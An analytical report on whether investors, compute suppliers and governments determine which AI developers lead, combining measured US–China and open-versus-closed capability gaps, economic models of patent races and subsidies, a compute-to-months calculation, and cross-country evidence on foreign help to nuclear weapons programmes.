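# Do outside backers decide who leads in AI?

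## What counts as a backer, a capability gap and an outcome

Building the most capable AI models takes billions of dollars, very large numbers of specialised chips and people who know how to use them. Few organisations have all of this themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, raise money from investors and rent much of their computing power from other companies. Google funds its AI laboratory from its own revenue. The Chinese developer Moonshot has the internet company Alibaba among its investors and, like other Chinese firms, faces American restrictions on the chips it can buy. Anyone who wants to predict which of these organisations will lead, or to influence which one does by giving or withholding support, needs to know how much outside help matters.

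In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Yet the research group Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. If outside money decided the race, one might expect such a large difference in investment to produce a longer lead.

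Part of the puzzle arises because the money figure overstates the difference in resources. Stanford HAI counts financing deals, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Its total excludes what large companies spend on AI out of their own profits, as well as China's government guidance funds, which are state-run investment funds that pursue both profit and policy goals. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. From 2013 to 2025, private investors put $757 billion into American AI companies and $132 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. Adding all the guidance money to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. This calculation is crude because the periods do not match, some deals may be counted twice, and American public money is missing. Still, the American advantage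 in capital shrinks considerably under a broader count.

### Backers and what they supply

A backer is a party outside an organisation that supplies it with something it needs in order to compete. Backers supply five kinds of thing:

- Capital, which lets a developer spend heavily before it has revenue.
- Compute, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models.
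- Know-how, the practical skill that people pick up through training and experience and that no blueprint or machine carries with it.
- Protection, which shields the challenger from competitors, hostile governments or, for a state with a weapons programme, attack.
- Guaranteed demand, a promise to buy the product before it can win customers on its merits.

One deal can provide several kinds of backing, and each party can back the other. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing capacity with the cloud company Oracle, to begin in 2027. The contract gives OpenAI compute and Oracle guaranteed demand. Such a contract counts as backing, although it resembles ordinary trade, because the seller can refuse to sell or a government can make it refuse.

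Internal capacity is the challenger's own skilled people, competent management, revenue and will to keep going after failures. It includes absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge. A laboratory with no one who can run a large training job gains little from a shipment of chips. The effects of internal capacity and outside help are therefore hard to separate, because the value of the help depends on who receives it.

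A parent company can be treated as a backer or as part of the developer. Google funds its laboratory, Google DeepMind, with revenue from its other businesses. If Google is the organisation being studied, that money is internal capacity, and Google is a frontier developer that needs no outside capital. If the laboratory is the organisation, Google is its backer, and one of the richest that any AI developer has. Both readings are valid, and a conclusion that holds under only one is weak, so an analysis of parent companies should use both.

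A backer can also be a competitor. Alibaba holds a stake in Moonshot, but it previewed a large model of its own three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026). A developer can get outside help without a backer through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes against the wishes of that model's owner.

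### How to measure a gap in months

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a capability gap is a challenger's distance from it. Analysts usually state the gap as the time since a leading model first reached the challenger's current score.

Epoch AI measures the gap between Chinese and American models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released so far and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better. The gap is the time between the two days. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

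A worked example shows how this behaves. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives these scores for the American models that set a new record that year:

| Release date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.22 |
| March 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 158.55 |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.71 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.48 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 with a score of 157.33, above GPT-5.3 Codex and 1.22 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, just outside the one-point margin. American developers therefore passed K3's level on March 5, 133 days before its release. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as tied with GPT-5.4 Pro, and the gap would have started on April 23 and been only 84 days. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70, so a quarter of a point is well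 within the uncertainty. The gap in months for any single model therefore has a wide margin of error.

The measured gap also depends on the day. Four weeks after K3's release, with no better Chinese model in the data, the same calculation gives 161 days. A challenger's gap is smallest on the day it releases a better model, then grows by a day each day until it improves on that model. Epoch averages the gap over every day, including those between releases, while commentators who judge a new model in its first week see the gap near its smallest.

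A challenger whose lag stays constant in months may also be falling further behind in what its models can do, because the frontier is advancing faster. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has gained 14 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. A seven-month lag was worth about 3.5 points at the old pace and is worth about 8 at the new one.

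Gaps quoted in points cause the opposite confusion. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, April 2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a difference in test scores at one moment, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising.

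### How large the gap is now

Most estimates of the capability gap for 2026 lie between three and seven months. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Epoch's seven-month average for Chinese models covers 2023 to about the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. For January to late May 2026, Epoch found open-weight models four months behind closed ones on average, but it used a generous rule. It recalculated the scores on many random redraws of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Requiring the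 open model's central score to be higher lengthens the gap to six months. The stricter figure seems more accurate, because the average difference over the same period was 8 points, which is close to seven months at 14 points a year.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on these tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On simulated attacks against whole computer networks, which require long chains of steps, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5,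 from November 2025. AISI cautions that these results do not carry over to other capabilities. They also predate Kimi K3, which AISI later tested jointly with its American counterpart and again found to be behind the leading closed American models. For general capabilities, AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data and estimated a lag of four to eight months.

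K3 briefly made the gap look smaller. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, suggested in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the lag had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". In September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates each model by how long humans take to do the tasks it completes half the time.

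In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a projection that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. It put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. In early September the best open model had trailed by three points on the same index, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its set of tests, which accounts for part of the increase from three points to 18.

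The most recent measurement shows a smaller gap. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. When Moonshot published the model's weights in early November, it matched a proprietary model that was 64 days old, and the other 29 days are the time since. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date. An 18-point deficit and a three-month lag can both be right if the American companies made most of their gains in those three months.

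### Why the gap in practice can be wider

All these figures rest on benchmarks, which probably make challengers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the nine public ones but eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are secret. Epoch AI lists the same problem among the limits of its own estimate. It also notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the published one.

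Evidence from ordinary use is similar. Agent Arena's ranking draws on whether real users confirm success, complain or correct an AI agent as it works for them. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. On one benchmark of command-line work in the same report, it scored 65.7, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. On a programming benchmark, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for Opus 5.5. A reader who saw only the command-line scores would have expected it to rank much higher than 13th. The rank doesn't measure how many months the model lags behind the leader, and several of the 12 models above it may come from the same company.

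Organisations also need enough hardware to run the models they download. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more AI chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. For an organisation short of compute, the gap between the top model and the best open model it can run is therefore wider than the published gap.

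The practical gap may also be smaller than the benchmark gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underrated them slightly. A long run of its network-attack test also cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so a user who needs many cheap attempts may prefer a model that lags behind. On balance, though, a benchmark gap is better read as a lower bound on the practical one, at least for difficult work.

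### Four meanings of "determine"

If a well-backed challenger catches up, the claim that its backers determined the outcome could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

- Backing is necessary: no challenger reaches the frontier without it. One challenger that got there alone would refute this.
- Backing is sufficient: a challenger with enough of it will reach the frontier whatever its internal capacity. One lavishly supported failure would refute this.
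- Backing changes the date: the challenger would have arrived anyway, but later. Testing this takes an estimate of when it would have arrived without help.
- Backing changes who leads: without it, a different organisation would be in front.

The last claim is the most demanding, and how demanding depends on the size of the gap. If a challenger trails by four months and a backer's chips speed it up by two, it reaches the same capability sooner but still after the leader. If the chips speed it up by five, it takes the lead, provided the leader doesn't find more help in response. Five months would have left a Chinese developer well behind in May 2024, when the gap was 14 months. Modest help can decide who is first when the gap is small, and this is one reason how gaps are measured matters so much to the argument about backers.

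The outcome could be reaching a fixed level of capability, reaching it by a certain date, or being ahead of everyone else, so it needs to be stated each time. A country that wants a working nuclear weapon may be content with reaching a fixed level, but AI companies and the governments behind them mostly talk about being ahead.

The 23-fold difference in investment and the seven-month lag don't settle any of the four claims. Chinese developers have backers too, so the comparison is between companies with more backing and companies with less. Nobody has observed what the gap would be if the two countries' companies had equal funds. It might disappear, or the Chinese companies might be ahead.

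### Backers choose whom they back

Even a strong link between backing and success may not mean that backing caused the success. A tutor who accepts only pupils with top marks may be an excellent teacher, but her pupils would have done well in their exams with almost anyone, so their results are weak evidence of how well she teaches. A fairer test would compare them with equally good pupils she turned away for lack of room.

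Backers get too much credit for success when they choose recipients who were likely to succeed anyway. This is called the selection effect. Investors look for strong teams with promising results, so a tally of well-funded companies that reached the frontier will make funding look more powerful than it is. The bias can also run the other way. If a government rescues its weakest firms, many may fail even if its money helped them all, making the funding look less effective than it was.

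## What models of technology races predict about outside help

A formal model avoids the selection effect, because the modeller decides who gets help and can rerun the race without it. But its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions. Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s, and a few simple models show which assumptions make a backer decisive and which make one nearly useless.

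### A race decided by resources and luck

Suppose a leader and a challenger are looking for the same discovery, and whoever finds it first takes the whole prize. Each side succeeds at a steady rate, h. With h = 0.5 a year, a side working alone would need two years on average. In any short interval each side's chance of success is proportional to its rate, so when one of them does succeed, the probability that it is the challenger is

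h_c / (h_c + h_l)

where h_c is the challenger's rate and h_l the leader's.

Suppose a side's rate of success is the square root of the product of its money and its internal capacity. Doubling both then doubles the rate, while doubling only the money raises it by 41%. If the leader has one unit of each, its rate is 1. A challenger with the same money and a quarter of the capacity has a rate of √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, so its chance of winning is 0.5/1.5, or one in three. If a backer quadruples the challenger's money, its rate rises to 1 and its chance of winning rises to one in two. Its expected time to success, if it had no rival, would also fall from two years to one.

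The same gift does less for a weaker challenger:

| Challenger's capacity | Chance with 1 unit of money | Chance with 4 units | Money needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 50% | 4 |
| 0.04 | 17% | 29% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 17% | 100 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | no amount is enough |

Outside money nearly doubles the chance of a challenger with a hundredth of the leader's capacity, but only to one in six. It doesn't help a challenger with no capacity at all. The leader may also find a backer. If the leader then quadruples its own money, a challenger with a quarter of its capacity falls back to a one-in-three chance, and the only lasting effect of the extra spending is an earlier discovery.

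Much of this depends on the square root, which is a guess about how well money can substitute for capacity. If the two work only in fixed proportions, the scarcer one limits the rate. The challenger's rate is then 0.25, its chance of winning is one in five, and quadrupling its money changes nothing until it also finds more skilled people. If money can replace capacity entirely, so that the rate is the average of the two, a challenger with no capacity and four units of money has a two in three chance of winning. Disagreements about whether money can buy a place at the frontier are often about how far money can replace capacity, which no model can settle.

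This kind of race also leaves out accumulated progress. A side's chance of success today does not depend on its earlier work, so the leader is faster than the challenger but never ahead. Studying how a challenger catches up requires a model in which progress accumulates.

### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) model a patent race in which each firm's chance of discovery rises with its accumulated experience. They assume that the research would be profitable for one firm working alone but would lose money for two firms that both continued to the end. Under those conditions, any head start, even a day, makes the follower drop out.

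The argument works backwards from the end of the race. As both firms gain experience, the leader eventually reaches a point where it would profit from continuing even against a competitor. The follower, with slightly less experience, has not reached that point. The leader is then certain to stay, so the follower must quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. It would have some chance of a lucky discovery, possibly almost as good as the leader's, but it could never become the favourite.

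In another version of the model, firms take one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm two or more steps behind gives up. A firm one step behind sometimes takes two steps and sometimes quits, and firms that are level both take two steps unless the finish is still far off. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) uses a similar model with a target of 16 steps and a prize of 20. If the firms start level, the theory predicts that both take two steps every period, tie, and keep 5.2 each after costs. If one starts two steps ahead, it takes one step per period and keeps 17.2, and the other gets nothing.

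A promise of guaranteed demand has roughly the same effect as raising the value of the prize. In the model, a more valuable prize makes level firms compete for longer and a follower one step behind more likely to leap ahead, but it has no effect on a follower two or more steps behind. To revive a distant follower, a backer has to supply progress itself, such as know-how that brings the follower within one step of the leader.

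Alternatively, the backer can cover the follower's losses. If the follower would then profit even against a competitor that never quits, it has no reason to drop out. Fudenberg and his co-authors also point out that if firms could commit to continuing whatever happened, there would be an equilibrium in which the leader drops out and the less experienced firm stays. They rule out such commitments because a firm acting in its own interest would break them, but a government or a very rich parent company may be able to make a commitment that others believe.

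A follower can leapfrog the leader when research has stages, because it may be the first to make a preliminary discovery, which puts it ahead and can drive out the old leader. It can also do so when firms see each other's efforts only after a delay, because it can catch up before the leader reacts. The shorter the delay, the lower the follower's chance of overtaking. A backer that wants to deter the leader therefore has reason to announce its support publicly, while one that wants to help the follower overtake has reason to keep it quiet, and it is hard to do both.

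In later models, the leader responds to the challenger. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) found the same pattern in a two-stage race. Any help to a challenger therefore also makes the leader speed up, which offsets part of the help. The prize still arrives sooner, which suits a backer who wants the technology developed more than one who cares who owns it. In Harris and Vickers's earlier *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A backer can change each of these, for example by supplying patient capital, so help other than money could matter too.

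Laboratory tests support the advantage of being ahead better than they support the prediction that followers quit. Kassab and Xie ran 470 races among 94 people, with a prize worth five Canadian dollars. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But on an effort scale from zero to two, players who were behind averaged 0.84 in the long races and 0.96 in the short ones, against about 1.5 for leaders. In some of those rounds the follower was only one step behind, where theory allows effort, but many followers evidently kept competing out of stubbornness. Zizzo (2002) tested the 1987 model in a paper also titled *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Players in a laboratory risk only small sums, so neither result is much evidence of how a company that could go bankrupt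 would behave.

The bigger doubt is whether AI development resembles a race for a single prize. Only one firm can win a patent, but an AI developer whose model is some months behind can still sell it, especially at a low price, and can try again with the next one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) raises the possibility that Chinese developers simply choose a different balance between capability and price. The more a challenger can earn from second place, the less pressure it faces to quit and the less it needs a backer just to stay in the race.

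### Subsidies that make a rival retreat

An argument that the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer made in the 1980s also depends on a government's ability to commit itself. They considered two firms from different countries that sell the same product in a third country, each choosing how much to produce. Either firm would like to make the other produce less by threatening to flood the market, but the threat isn't credible because carrying it out would lose money. A government can make its firm's threat credible by setting a subsidy in advance.

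Suppose, for example, that two firms compete in a market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold and each unit costs 40 to make. Without subsidies, each firm sells 20 units at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 400. If one government pays its firm 15 per unit, that firm expands to 30 units, its rival cuts back to 15, and the price falls to 55. The subsidised firm's profit rises to 900, of which 450 is taxpayers' money, so its country has a net gain of 450, up from 400. The rival's profit falls from 400 to 225.

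In this model, backing a firm changes market shares far more than it changes the backer's own gain. Driving the rival out would take a subsidy of 60 per unit, which would lower the price to the cost of production and leave the country earning nothing. If the other government also subsidizes its firm, each one's best subsidy is 12 per unit and the two firms again have equal market shares. Each country then earns 288, less than if neither had subsidized.

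The result also depends on how the firms compete. In 1986 Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed that if firms with somewhat different products set prices instead of quantities, the government's best policy is usually a tax. AI companies choose quantities when they build data centres years ahead, and prices when they charge for access to a model. The theory alone therefore can't determine whether subsidising an AI company would be worthwhile. A government would also need to know a good deal about costs and demand.

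### Coming late and being able to learn

In the patent models, being behind is only a disadvantage. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that poor countries also have "advantages of relative backwardness", because they can adopt technology that richer countries have already paid to develop. Borrowing is cheaper than inventing, and the borrower avoids the inventor's dead ends. Similarly, an AI developer that is behind can know that a method works before spending anything on it.

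Many countries that started late have not caught up. *Asian Successes vs. Middle Eastern Failures*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, compares countries that were about equally poor in 1960. By 2000, income per person in South Korea and Taiwan had passed 60% of the level in industrialised countries, while in Egypt, Morocco and Syria it was still below 20%. The essay attributes much of the difference to the Asian countries' willingness to bring in foreign technology and their ability to use it, though it notes that growth also paid for some of the technology and schooling.

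That ability is absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave it its standard form in 1989, when they argued that a firm's own research does two jobs: it produces discoveries, and it lets the firm understand other people's. In simplified form,

useful knowledge = own research + γ × outside knowledge

where γ, the share of outside knowledge that the firm can use, itself grows with the firm's own research. Suppose that γ is own research divided by own research plus 40, and that 100 units of knowledge are available outside. A firm doing 10 units of research can use a fifth of it and ends up with 30. If it doubles its own research to 20, it can use a third and ends up with 53. Of the 23 units it gains, 13 come from understanding outsiders better. A backer who instead doubles the outside knowledge takes the firm from 30 to 50. For a firm that does no research, the backer's contribution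 is worth zero.

Each input raises the value of the other, so splitting the credit for a success between them by percentage has no clear meaning. Comparing Gerschenkron with Cohen and Levinthal also suggests that help should work best for a challenger that is moderately far behind, because one close behind has little left to borrow and one very far behind may not be able to use what it borrows. Kassab and Xie's experiment also found a motivational effect. Players received a bonus step whenever both worked in the same round, and they worked harder in the round after receiving one.

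### Why a leader may withhold help

The leader often has the best chips and know-how to offer, but it also has reasons to refuse. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. In peace, each country keeps the goods it makes, but in a conflict they fight over all the goods, and their weapons determine how much each gets. If the leader shares a dual-use technology, one that helps make both goods and weapons, there are more goods to fight over, but its opponent is better armed.

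In the extreme case where conflict is certain and each country's share of the goods equals its share of the weapons, the model implies that a leader able to transfer its technology completely would refuse if the laggard were less than an eighth as productive as itself, and agree if the laggard were closer. Very poor laggards put everything they have into weapons, so the leader prefers to keep them poor. If the laggard can absorb only enough technology to reach 60% of the leader's productivity, the threshold for agreeing rises from 12.5% to 22.5%. If it can't get past a third, the leader never agrees. Camacho and colleagues call this a "low-technology trap", in which the countries least able to use foreign technology are also the least likely to receive it. This makes the effect of backing harder to study, because weak countries that are refused help never appear in the data as cases where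 help failed.

The model does not fit AI neatly. It implies that leaders withhold technology from countries far behind, yet the United States restricts chip sales to China, whose best AI models are only months behind. One explanation is that the model has no prize for being first. In patent races, that prize gives the leader a strong reason to stop a close follower from catching up. Another is that the model measures gaps in the productivity of whole economies, and China's economy may be further behind than its AI laboratories.

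Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Where sanctions were in place, doubling the technological distance between a leader and a laggard was associated with about 6% fewer patents flowing to the laggard. Doubling the laggard's own patent count, the measure of absorptive capacity, was associated with about 17% more. Sanctions alone made no clear difference. These results agree with the theory, but companies file patents abroad mainly to protect their sales, so patent flows are an indirect measure of a government's willingness to share. The effect of absorptive capacity also loses statistical significance under the strictest definition of leaders and laggards.

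Recipients can also refuse technology. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022), an earlier version of the work by Camacho and colleagues, considers technology that helps make only consumer goods. A laggard that accepts it has more output worth seizing, so the leader arms itself more heavily, and the laggard may be better off refusing it.

### From chips to months

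None of these models says how many months a backer's help is worth. For compute, a simple calculation can give a rough answer. Effective compute is the amount of computing power a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and data. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, and that everyone's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. A challenger with a fraction f of the leader's compute then has what the leader had

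ln(1/f) / ln(g) years ago.

Estimates from around 2024 put annual growth at about fourfold for training compute and about threefold for efficiency, which makes g about 12. A challenger with a tenth of the leader's compute then trails by ln 10/ln 12 = 0.93 years, or 11 months. A backer who triples the challenger's compute cuts the lag to just under six months.

Newer estimates of growth are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch's Anson Ho gave a personal best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Multiplying the two central figures gives 50-fold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, the lag falls to seven months, and to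 3.7 months after the backer's help.

| Growth in efficiency a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Lag after a backer triples it | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 12.0 months | 6.3 months | 5.7 |
| 3× | 15× | 10.2 months | 5.3 months | 4.9 |
| 10× | 50× | 7.1 months | 3.7 months | 3.4 |
| 50× | 250× | 5.0 months | 2.6 months | 2.4 |

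The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more cautiously estimates that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, which implies a lag of eight to 12 months before any outside help. On any of these figures, a given shipment of chips is worth fewer months when progress is faster.

The central estimate of seven months matches the average lag that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models, but the match means little. The plausible range runs from five to 12 months, Chinese developers differ widely in how much compute they have, and the calculation rests on false assumptions whose errors partly cancel out.

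One assumption is that both sides have equally good algorithms, but leading companies probably find improvements sooner, which lengthens the challenger's lag. They spend most of their compute on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and can pay junior researchers roughly twice what the Chinese developer DeepSeek pays.

Another assumption is that an improved algorithm helps small and large developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more at larger scale, one of them the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its experiments used far less compute than a frontier model does, so the argument depends on a long extrapolation. If it were entirely right, and efficiency rose only because compute did, the lag would depend on compute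 growth alone. A challenger with a tenth of the compute would trail by ln 10/ln 5 years, or 17 months, and a backer who tripled its compute would shorten that lag by eight months, more than twice the reduction in the central estimate.

Leaks, by contrast, help challengers catch up. The calculation assumes that challengers learn nothing from the leader, but researchers change jobs, companies publish results, and some developers distil stronger models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make a challenger's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. A threefold gain would shorten the lag by 3.4 months, as much as the backer's chips would. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Combined with fivefold growth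 in the challenger's own compute, that implies a lag of about five to six months. Copying can close the gap, but a challenger would need some other advantage to take the lead.

The calculation also assumes that the ratio of compute stays constant, so the backer has to keep giving. Both sides' compute grows fivefold a year in the model. If the challenger's grows only threefold in the year after the one-off tripling, it falls from 30% to 18% of the leader's, and the challenger's lag grows from 3.7 months to 5.3. That erases about half the benefit of the tripling. Leading companies can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

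### When backing should decide a race

Together, the models suggest that a backer can determine who leads only under fairly specific conditions. Any of these models could prove wrong when checked against the historical record.

- The help relieves the binding constraint. Chips should speed up a developer that has good researchers waiting for machines and do little for one that lacks the researchers. If both kinds of recipient improve equally, money and hardware can replace skill more easily than the theory of absorptive capacity allows.
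- The recipient can already do a good part of the work. Among challengers that receive the same help, those with more experience beforehand should gain more, at least until they are close to the frontier. Regular success by recipients who started with almost nothing would count heavily against this.
- The help is large compared with the gap. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, erasing a three-month lag takes 2.7 times as much compute, a seven-month lag takes about ten times as much, and a 14-month lag takes nearly 100 times. Tripling a challenger's compute should therefore change who leads only when the gap is about three months or less, unless a new method reshuffles the order.
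- The backer is committed for long enough. Challengers with support that survives failures should stay in races that others abandon, and those with a single grant should slip back as it runs out.
- The leader can't match the help or cut it off. Where the leader has equally generous backers of its own, outside support should bring the technology forward and leave the order of finish mostly unchanged.

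## Foreign help in nuclear weapons programmes, measured across countries

Models of races predict that outside help most benefits challengers that already have some capacity of their own. Political scientists can check this against the history of nuclear weapons because they have recorded which countries received help with a bomb, when, and from whom. The best-known attempt, Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), compared 156 countries from 1945 to 2000.

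The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing fissile material, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. A country can make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel (reprocessing), or it can enrich natural uranium by raising the share of the rare isotope uranium-235.

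Kroenig counts assistance as "sensitive" if a more advanced nuclear state helped a country design or build weapons, gave it significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Help with research reactors, power stations, uranium mining or missiles does not count.

Sensitive help should speed up a programme in several ways. A proven design spares engineers from having to invent one, and suppliers with a strategic interest in the recipient often charge little or nothing. Experienced foreigners also bring know-how, such as how to run enrichment centrifuges, which spin at about 300 metres a second and often crash when beginners operate them. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan for this reason until its enrichment plant was fully working. Finally, a country that imports a plant can have a working capability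 before its opponents organise against it.

### Twelve recipients and nine bombs

Twelve countries received sensitive help by 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by then. Six of the 144 countries that received no such help also acquired it, so sensitive help was neither necessary nor sufficient. But a quarter of the recipients acquired the bomb, compared with 4% of the other countries. If suppliers had chosen recipients at random, three or more of the nine nuclear powers would have been among the twelve only about 2% of the time.

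Sorting the recipients by the kind of help they got makes the pattern sharper:

| Help received | Recipients | Had the bomb by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Included a weapon design | Israel, Pakistan, Libya | 2 of 3 |
| Enrichment and reprocessing, no confirmed design | China, Brazil, Iran, North Korea | 1 of 4 |
| Reprocessing only | Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Egypt, Algeria | 0 of 5 |

Twelve cases are too few to establish that larger packages of help work better, and suppliers may have given most to the recipients they thought most serious. But the table does show that a yes-or-no measure hides large differences in how much help countries received. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Kroenig puts this in the same category as French help to Egypt with reprocessing,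 although he also says suppliers repeatedly turned Egypt away.

Success rates also don't account for how long each country had to use the help. Libya and North Korea first received help in 1997, three years before the data end. North Korea tested a device in 2006, so a later cut-off would give four successes in twelve.

### What the hazard model estimates

Kroenig accounts for time with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without the bomb gets it in a given year. The simplest version divides the number of countries that got the bomb by the total country-years spent without it. The twelve recipients of sensitive help spent about 185 country-years between first receiving it and either getting the bomb or reaching the year 2000. Three of them got the bomb, a rate of 1.6 per hundred country-years. Six of the other countries got it in roughly 5,700 country-years, a rate of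 0.1 per hundred.

Kroenig's version, the Cox proportional-hazards model, also adjusts for differences between countries:

risk this year = baseline risk × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the country, such as whether it has ever received sensitive help (1 if so, 0 if not), and each b is a number estimated from the data. The other facts include income per person, industrial capacity, democracy, trade, whether the country has a lasting rival and whether a nuclear-armed ally protects it. For sensitive help, b is 2.093, and e^2.093 is 8.1. A country that has received help therefore has 8.1 times the risk of a similar country that has not, an increase of 711%.

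The estimate depends heavily on which countries Kroenig compares. The ranges below follow from his standard errors.

| Comparison | Risk with help, relative to risk without | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, no adjustment | 27.7 times | 4.3 to 179 |
| All countries, adjusted | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only the 18 countries with a weapons programme, adjusted | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 |
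| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 |

The 4.4 in the third row is the 338% increase that Kroenig reports for countries already pursuing the bomb. It is the most relevant figure for a race, where every competitor is already pursuing the goal. Its range starts barely above one, and a value of one would mean no effect.

Industrial capacity has a larger estimated effect than foreign help. Kroenig counts a country as industrially capable if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Meeting both conditions raises the risk of acquiring the bomb by 2,986%, making it about 31 times as high, and by 2,546% among countries with a programme. The comparison is loose because steel and electricity partly measure a country's size. Still, industry would not matter this much if the bomb went mainly to countries with generous suppliers.

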